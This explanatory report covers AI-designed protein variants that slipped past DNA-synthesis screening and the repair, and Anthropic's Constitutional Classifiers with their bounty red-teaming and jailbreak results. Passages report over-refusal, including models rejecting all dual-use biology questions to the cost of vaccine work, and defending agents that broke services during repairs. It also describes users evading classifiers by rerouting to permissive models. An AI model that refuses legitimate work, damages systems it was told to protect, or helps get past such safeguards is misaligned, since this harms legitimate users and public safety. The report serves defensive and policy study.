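### The larger test and the repair

The team then extended the test from ricin to many other hazardous proteins, including botulinum and Shiga toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story from the journal *Science*. The researchers presented four commercial screening systems with variants, more than 75,000 in total according to heise online's *Study*. The tools differed widely, and Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that some could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

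The developers changed their software, and when the team tested it again, the tools detected on average 97% of the variants that looked more likely to work. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work, after which DNA makers around the world received a patch.

The 97% detection rate is an average over the tools, while a DNA maker's protection depends on the one it uses. The figure also leaves out variants that a computer rated less likely to work, and some of those ratings may be wrong. About 3% of the more plausible variants still got through. However, an attacker wouldn't know which variants worked and would probably have to order many of them to find out. At a 97% detection rate, an order for 20 variants would set off about 19 alarms, and even one should make the supplier look closely at the customer.

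A more basic limit is that nobody had shown that the variants were poisonous. The team used computer measures to judge which variants probably kept the original protein's function. A predicted shape is a reasonable clue, but a protein can fold almost correctly and still do nothing. An unknown share of the 75,000 designs would therefore not work as toxins, so the number that the old software missed overstates the danger.

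A later laboratory study made and tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) summarise its result in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* as evidence that the AI tools tested may not be good enough for an attacker's purpose. A protein has to change a great deal to escape the repaired software, and may then no longer work. This is reassuring about both the threat and the repair, but it applies only to the design tools tested, and harmless proteins may not be a perfect guide to toxins.

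### Publishing without handing over the data

Wittmann and colleagues disclosed the flaw publicly in a preprint in December 2024, more than a year after the confidential report. *Science* published the final study on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Its appendix includes the original report on ricin, which McKelvey had advised the team two years earlier to keep confidential. By then, DNA makers had the patch, so the report was less useful to an attacker.

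The study also came with a framework for managed access, in which a journal prints the argument and the main results while a trusted organisation holds the material that could help someone cause harm. Microsoft writes that *Science* now regards the framework as a model for publishing sensitive research. The same group used managed access for its 2026 follow-up study. Anyone who wants the supplementary data, which include the test sequences and each tool's results, has to apply to IBBIS.

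Managed access is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Full publication would have given attackers a large collection of candidate designs and a record of which tools missed which ones. If the team had published nothing, other DNA makers could not have known that they needed a repair, and other scientists could not have questioned the result. Managed access still has drawbacks. Outsiders can read that the tools caught 97% of the variants but can't check the figure without permission, and IBBIS took part in the research that it now controls access to. Somebody also has to decide which applicants are legitimate, as with RAND's tiered access.

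### What made a repair possible

The team could reach most of the people needed to repair the screening. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main association, has more than 40 member companies and organisations in 10 countries. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, estimate that it represents a majority of the world market. Many DNA makers rely on the same few screening tools, so a change to one tool protects every company that uses it. James Diggans, the consortium's chair, also ran biosecurity at Twist and became a co-author of the study.

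All the developers tested their tools on the same variants, which served as the attacks, and on harmless sequences, which showed whether a repair had made the software flag everything. This reduced the need for a judge, because a tool either flagged a sequence or did not, and the developers could change it and try again.

It also helped that the defence was software. Horvitz imagined biosecurity updates arriving in the background, the way Windows updates do. A new version of a screening tool doesn't need a factory, a treaty or any action by customers. Many of RAND's nine measures lack these advantages. Early warning of outbreaks, for example, needs laboratories and staff in many countries.

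The same people chose the attacks, helped with the repairs and reported the result. Their cooperation made the work faster, but an outside red team with no stake in the repair might have chosen harder variants.

### Who uses the repair and who doesn't have to screen

The repair counts as deployed on the four-level maturity scale because it works in software that checks real orders. DNA makers worldwide received the patch, but some may not have installed it, and some don't screen orders at all. Gammack calls the present arrangement largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that don't.

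In 2024, no country legally required DNA makers to screen orders, according to Wheeler and colleagues. The United States came closest with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released that April. The framework made screening a condition of federal funding, so government-funded biologists would have to buy from companies that screened. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the part of the US health department responsible for emergency preparedness.

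The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy will take effect in stages, and fully in October 2027. Certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

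NIST will also run red-team tests on both the screening software and the suppliers. If it does this regularly, it will turn what Microsoft did once into routine maintenance. But NIST's duties depend on the availability of funds, and the policy still leaves many buyers and machines outside the rules:

| Buyer, supplier or machine | Position under the November 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory with federal life-science funding | Must buy DNA and DNA-making machines from certified suppliers |
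| Privately funded laboratory, company or individual | No obligation |
| Supplier with both kinds of customer | May screen its private customers but doesn't have to |
| Supplier with only private customers | No obligation |
| New benchtop machine from a certified supplier | Must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Benchtop machine already in use | No obligation, though the policy encourages makers to buy old machines back |

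Benchtop machines print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees an order. The rule for new machines therefore covers synthesis that a repair to suppliers' software could not, but only gradually, as laboratories replace their equipment.

Outside experts gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, who packed the test tubes for the 2023 White House briefing, thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. He also warned that a determined buyer could spread purchases among suppliers, and hoped that companies would screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that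 the rules apply only in the United States and that there are other ways to alter an organism's DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, whatever its origin.

Congress could extend the screening duty to all DNA makers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require them to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial testing. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and have NIST test screening tools against AI-designed sequences. California is also considering a state law.

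The companies that would have to obey these laws largely support them. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA makers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a Washington think tank that helped organise the letter. The DNA makers have a commercial interest, since a law would make their cheaper rivals pay for screening, as they already do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, among the risks. The DNA makers' argument about unfair competition is nevertheless sound.

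Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins suggests that US rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign DNA makers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. This works best for companies that sell a lot to the United States, while a small supplier with only local customers would have little reason to change.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets industry-wide targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic red-team tests. A realistic test would have to cover the whole purchase, including what staff do after an alarm. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* announced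 such tests for 2024 and 2025, using different sorts of customers and sequences, but no results appear to be public. IFP, a think tank that published the plan behind Sentinel Bio's targets, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on securing DNA orders.

### How long similarity can remain the test

The repaired tools still flag sequences mainly by their resemblance to known hazards. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues published a follow-up testing the limits of that approach. They checked whether the four tools still recognised the redesigned proteins when an order contained only parts of them, using nearly 900,000 pieces cut from 5,505 hazardous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones.

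They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both missed dangers and false alarms into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it lets through, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that classifies 90% of each kind correctly scores 0.8, and one that classifies 75% of each correctly scores 0.5.

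Two of the four tools did about as well on pieces as on whole sequences, without further repair. A third missed more as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of the last two did better. On the shortest pieces that the US policy covers, the four tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a DNA maker's choice of software matters a lot. Wittmann and colleagues also warn that a tool that does well against traditional threats may do worse against heavily engineered ones, so a DNA maker has to decide which threat to put first.

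Wittmann and colleagues conclude that even a determined attacker is still likely to trigger an alarm. The result is a little weaker than it looks, because they took their dangerous samples only from variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole. The study therefore shows that the tools still detect most of what they had already flagged, but not how they handle the variants that got past the repaired tools.

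Some of the people who repaired similarity screening are also among its main critics. Seven of the *Science* study's twelve authors, including Horvitz and Wittmann, helped write *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026), which argues that screening must start to predict what a protein does. It points out that current methods can miss dangerous proteins that come from unlisted organisms or that AI has heavily redesigned, and can flag harmless genes merely because they come from a dangerous organism.

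How urgent this is depends on how much AI can change a natural protein sequence before the protein stops working. Abel and colleagues cite working proteins that already differ substantially from anything in nature. Wittmann and colleagues argue that evading the repaired tools takes more extreme changes, which current design models appear largely unable to make. Both can be right, since a protein may differ substantially from natural ones and still be similar enough for the tools to flag. But Wittmann and colleagues agree that existing tools will become ineffective if design models become able to make such changes.

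Current methods cannot predict the function of every protein. Abel and colleagues propose that suppliers take on an easier task, which is to confidently rule out that a sequence has one particular harmful function. A small specialised model could label each sequence "no", "probably yes" or "not sure", and people would review those with the last two labels. The work would start with toxins, because scientists understand best how those work, and then move on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. The task looks feasible because working proteins are rare and follow regular physical patterns. Even for a simple binding function, fewer than one in 10¹¹ sequences may perform it.

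Regulators have also had trouble moving from screening by resemblance to screening by function. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October 2026 that the older US standard was due to make this change on 13 October, but the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The November policy replaced that standard within weeks. It makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and therefore for the difficult definitions. According to Wittmann and colleagues, work on function-based screening has begun, but no such tool is ready for routine use.

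Training these models creates its own information hazard. A model must learn to recognise disguised toxins from examples, and a collection of changes that leave a toxin working would be useful to an attacker. Abel and colleagues therefore want to start with toxins that the open literature already describes in detail, and to use harmless substitutes where possible. For more sensitive cases they propose tiers of access. Model developers would use the data in secure institutions, trusted DNA makers and software firms would receive the trained model but not the examples, and everyone else would send sequences to an online screening service.

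## Repeated attack and repair of a developer's safeguards against weapons misuse

Anthropic tests the filters on its Claude models more openly than the Microsoft-led team tested DNA screening. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The red team is mostly outsiders who compete for payment by trying to break the filters, and the blue team is Anthropic's safeguards researchers. Anthropic repairs the weaknesses the red team finds, then invites more attacks. The judge is mainly an automated grader that the blue team built.

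### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. The researchers begin with a "constitution", two lists of rules in ordinary English. One list names forbidden subjects, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the other names permitted subjects, such as school chemistry and common medicines. Anthropic's web post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

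The researchers turn the rules into a filter in five steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on all the subjects in both lists, and then writes answers to them.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests, which they collect from contractors.
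4. Two classifiers, which are themselves language models, learn from the labelled examples. One screens the user's request and the other screens Claude's answer.
5. The researchers choose the score at which each classifier blocks. They try to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping refusals of harmless requests below a fixed limit.

The second classifier scores Claude's answer as it is being written. It updates the score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score gets too high. It has to react early because the user has already seen everything written before the stop. When Sharma and colleagues examined about 10,000 attacks, harmful information had appeared before the block in about 1% of them.

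A more obvious repair would be to train Claude itself to refuse every attack that has worked. Sharma and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but the refusals did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

### How a weakness becomes a new rule

Suppose the rules forbid help with making a restricted chemical but don't mention buying it, and a red-teamer obtains detailed advice on how to buy some. The researchers add buying to the forbidden list. A language model then writes many new requests and answers about buying restricted chemicals, along with harmless ones about buying ordinary products. The software varies these examples, and the researchers retrain the classifiers on them. They test the new version on attacks that were not in the training examples. They also need to repeat older tests, because a classifier can improve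 overall and still become more vulnerable to one type of attack.

The repair can be quick because nobody has to collect and label dangerous conversations by hand. Sharma and colleagues say they adapted their classifiers this way when they noticed weaknesses during development. The procedure also corrects filters that block harmless questions. If a filter blocks questions about swimming-pool chlorine, for example, the researchers can add that subject to the permitted list.

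But a new rule helps only if the classifier has learned the wrong boundary. One report from the first round of testing looked like a complete break, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed that error.

### A private bounty and a public demonstration

The first round was a private competition through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, of whom 183 actively took part over two months. They received ten questions related to weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. It usually describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, which reflects the low end of its estimated range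 of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because a novice would need help with many steps and could not recognise a wrong answer. For a complete break, one method had to get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports described a method that did this, though nine described methods that succeeded on more than six questions. When answers had to match the full detail of an unprotected model, no method succeeded on more than five.

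However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a filter that strict will stop many attacks too. The judge, a language model that graded each answer against a checklist of expected points, was also easier to beat than the filter. The highest-scoring participants mostly collected points for general technical information, and Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

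The developer then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In an automated test of 10,000 generated attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

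Anthropic opened a chemical-weapons version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions. Almost 14,000 people tried it. The 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it, according to Anthropic. No one obtained answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team, did so over the next two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

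The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and repair a weakness. But a real attacker can continue for longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

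### How much a partial defence helps

To estimate the value of a filter that leaks some information, Sharma and colleagues imagine a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with full answers and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their best red-teamer, they assume that the filter lets through full answers for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

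0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

An attacker using the protected model is (0.77/0.95)ᴺ times as likely to complete all N steps as one using an unprotected model. That ratio is 35% for five steps and about 1/36,000 for fifty. Sharma and colleagues simulated the fifty-step project and reported a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker has only one try at each step. With two independent tries, the chance of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.23² ≈ 0.947 with the filter and 1 − 0.05² ≈ 0.998 without it. Over fifty steps, the filter reduces the attacker's chances by a factor of only about 13. Real novices can ask again or search the web. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

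### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing of the original design uncovered two broad kinds of attack that it handled badly. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, so neither could detect harm that was clear only from the two together. No new rule could fix this, so the researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the request. This increased the computation needed for screening by 50%.

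They reduced the compute needed by screening in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a better classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because flagging an exchange leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers Claude has already computed while writing. In its basic form, it calculates

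probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of Claude's internal values at a given token, *w* and *b* are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

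The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The later reward programmes used eight questions and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Costs in the table are relative to the original design, which is set at 100.

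| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Methods that answered all eight questions | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
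| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to computing, whereas the 2025 system added 23.7%.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the final version's rate is based on a single vulnerability found in about 1,736 hours of work. If that version were no better than the original design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. If it were only as good as the exchange classifier, the chance would be about 48%. The final version is probably better than the original, but these results are not enough to show that it is better than the two designs in between. The rounds also differed because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards along the way.

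Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues tested it under two of the attacks. The gap between 32% and 49% worried them because it suggests attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

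### What false refusals cost

Suppose that Claude receives 10 million harmless requests a day, each from a different person. This volume is purely illustrative. The number of people turned away is the volume multiplied by the refusal rate:

| Version | Refusal rate | People turned away per day |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype in the private competition | 44% | 4,400,000 |
| Improved method with the prototype's rules | 1.74% | 174,000 |
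| Chemical-weapons version of 2025 | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Final version of 2026 | 0.05% | 5,000 |

The rates are not exactly comparable. The 0.38% is an increase over the model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all live traffic that the filter flagged in a month, which may include some requests that were rightly flagged. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the drop is only about a third when measured from Anthropic's later figure for the original design, 0.073%. The final version also refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it, a small drawback given that it needs much less computing power.

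Refusals can also be much more common in some fields than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If 1% of the 10 million requests concerned chemistry or biology and all 5,000 refusals fell on them, one in twenty of those requests would be refused. Anthropic seems willing to have its strongest models refuse many legitimate questions. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Claude Fable 5 and other recent models reject all dual-use biology questions, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. This hinders people who develop vaccines, and safeguards against hacking can likewise hinder people who defend computers.

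Nearly all refusals would concern innocent people, as with the shared warnings in RAND's strategy. If 100 attackers a day were hidden among the 10 million harmless users and the final version stopped 95 of the attackers, 98% of refusals would go to harmless users. A developer that wants to identify attackers needs other evidence, such as repeated attempts.

### Official tests of how long safeguards hold

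Developers choose the terms of their own competitions, so government tests are a useful check. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models from many companies. In its most recent overall assessment, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier.

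Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported in a talk how long it took to break models' safeguards. According to the summary of Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A single model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributed the improvement to the effort companies put into their defences.

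AISI had listed no second edition of the report by late November 2026, but in February it had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Indian Express' version of a New York Times article from May, reported that AISI's red team had got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

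Safeguards that take an expert six or seven hours to break will deter most casual users, but not a group with weeks to spare. The teams in RAND's attack-planning study, for instance, had seven weeks. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it without repeating the work. The time the developer takes to notice and fix the weakness therefore matters as much as the time the first expert took to find it.

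### Attacks that avoid the filter

An attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research group FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and made 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200 on each. It describes its standard as a minimum, since an expert with new methods might do better.

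Real users have moved between models in this way. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* summarises five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Because the classifier blocked a real user's request, it counts as a deployed countermeasure on the four-level maturity scale. But the request came through an intermediary platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator later regained access under new identities. In another case, the classifiers kept a bird flu researcher from using the most capable models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones. Anthropic thought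 this gave only limited uplift. It was also hard to tell whether such work was malicious.

Safeguards also fail when they are not switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in which its biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. Red-teamers attacking the public version could not have discovered this. The red-team rounds also used fixed questions in a chat window, and Sharma and colleagues leave open how well the classifiers work in other settings.

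The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't monitor that copy for misuse or install a repair on it. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI has seen more limited progress in defending open-weight models.

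Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI published a test of this safeguard on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effect might not last if somebody trained the model further.

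## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Researchers can test a cyberattack from start to finish, unlike a biological attack, and AI systems now both attack and defend in these tests. Since April 2026, Anthropic has run a large programme to find flaws in widely used software, and it publishes counts showing how far the flaws get towards being fixed.

### DARPA's two contests

In August 2016, seven machines competed without human help in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Each machine received the same unfamiliar programs, written for a simplified operating system. It had to find flaws in them, repair its own copies and show that it could break into its opponents' copies. DARPA multiplied the scores for attack and defence by an availability score, which measured how well a machine's own services kept working. A machine that protected a service by switching it off therefore scored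 nothing for it. Mayhem won the final and then lost to human teams.

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025, using real software and large language models. The organisers planted flaws in copies of open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven teams reached the final with systems that had to work without human help. A discovery counted only if the system supplied an input that triggered the flaw. A repair had to block that input and leave the program passing its normal tests. Repairs earned more points than discoveries, and teams lost points for late or wrong submissions.

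DARPA planted between 60 and 70 flaws for the final. The seven systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and submitted repairs for 11 of those. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to a repair at 45 minutes. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

These totals combine the work of all seven systems, so a user with only one of them should expect less. Planting the flaws let the judges measure how many the systems missed, which isn't possible in ordinary software. But the final had no live attackers, and the teams didn't have to persuade a maintainer to accept a repair or wait for users to install it, so the 45 minutes cover only part of the process.

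Four of the seven teams immediately published their systems as open-source software, and the other three agreed to do the same. DARPA and a US health research agency added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used the tools on software in critical infrastructure. When the contest ended, the tools were prototypes on the four-level maturity scale. A tool counts as a deployed countermeasure only where a software project runs it routinely.

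### Agents that attack and defend at the same time

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested AI defenders against live attackers in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had two AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions. One agent defended the team's own machine while the other attacked the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so a better model could not explain any difference between attack and defence.

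A match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agent had full administrative access to its machine, while the attacking agent received only the opponent's network address. The platform kept checking whether each team's services still worked and took points away when they did not. With two teams in each match, the study has 46 results for each role:

| What counts as success | Teams out of 46 | Rate | 95% interval |
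|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| The defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| The defender repairs a flaw and the service stays fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| The defender does both and no attacker gets in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

By the loosest standard, defence looks nearly twice as successful as attack, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.019). When the defender must also keep the service running, attack is 4.3 percentage points ahead, with a 95% interval from 13.6 points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 points in the attackers'. Balassone and colleagues call this near-parity, but the interval is also compatible with a substantial advantage for either side.

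The defending agents often broke things unrelated to the flaw by changing login settings and other working parts of the machine during repairs. Of the 25 teams that repaired something, 14 lost availability at some point. About two-thirds of the teams that repaired nothing kept full marks for availability, according to the scores that Balassone and colleagues list for each match. A successful attack decided only 3 of the 11 matches with a winner, and lost uptime decided the other eight. For a hospital or a power station, a repair that stops the service can be as harmful as some intrusions.

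Although the last row of the table shows a 15% rate of complete defence, attackers got into only 13 of the 46 machines. Most of the 33 that survived didn't meet the strictest standard, and in some cases the attacking agent failed to find a way in. The rates for attack and defence also measure different tasks. In the second row, a defender succeeds by repairing one flaw, even if several others remain open.

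The short matches favoured defence because a complete intrusion usually takes several steps, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. Defenders also benefited from administrative access, but they had to start on a machine they had never seen, whereas a real operator should know what normally runs on theirs. People had to step in when agents got stuck, so the agents were not fully autonomous. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the study, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt tools of this kind. The paper's measurements are more useful than that advice because they account for the harm a bad repair can do.

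A related test, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), sets different models against each other in 20-minute matches on ten machines. This design is better for choosing a model than for comparing attack and defense, since a team may win because its model is stronger at both.

### Claude in contests against human attackers

Longer contests with human attackers are closer to real network defence. In February 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a qualifier for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the western United States, where student teams defend a vulnerable network for eight hours while the organisers act as a live red team. Claude placed 10th of 28. The red team attacked it less aggressively than it attacked the students, but Anthropic's staff had accidentally given Claude an outdated tool.

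Claude then placed 6th of 9 in the regional final in March, which lasted 16 hours over two days. It had better tools and separate agents for tasks such as strengthening the network and responding to incidents, and it kept some services running through attacks that did more damage to the students' services. The comparison was still uneven, because the students also had to protect equipment such as security cameras, which Anthropic could not reproduce for Claude.

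Some of the failures were specific to language models. One server played a text animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled the model's working memory, and the automatic summary that replaced the conversation omitted the fact that Claude was trying to log in, so the next copy of Claude lacked that information. This weakness matters especially for defenders, who have to keep track of a whole network for days, while an attacker may succeed within an hour.

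These results are out of date. In 2025, Claude failed to solve any challenges in two of the hardest puzzle-style hacking contests. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. Those simulations tested attack, so they provide little evidence of how well a current model would defend a network against human attackers.

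### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

A flaw in real software passes through six stages. Someone finds it, someone confirms it is real, and the finder reports it to the maintainers, the people responsible for the program. The maintainers write a repair and release it, and users install the new version. Until they do, an attacker who knows about the flaw can still use it.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives an unusually detailed view of these stages. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own important software. Within a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Separately, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. In red-team and blue-team terms, Claude is the red team, the maintainers are the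 blue team, and six outside security firms judge what Claude finds.

A public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source part of the work. On 2 November 2026 it gave these counts for Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | What has happened | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Claude has produced a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | An outside firm has checked it and judged it real | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed |
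| Reported | The maintainers have received a report | 5,087 |
| Repaired and released | The maintainers have published a fix | 629 |
| Installed | Users run the fixed version | No count |

The rows don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside check. Some of those maintainers had asked for everything at once. The other 1,862 reports went through one of the firms.

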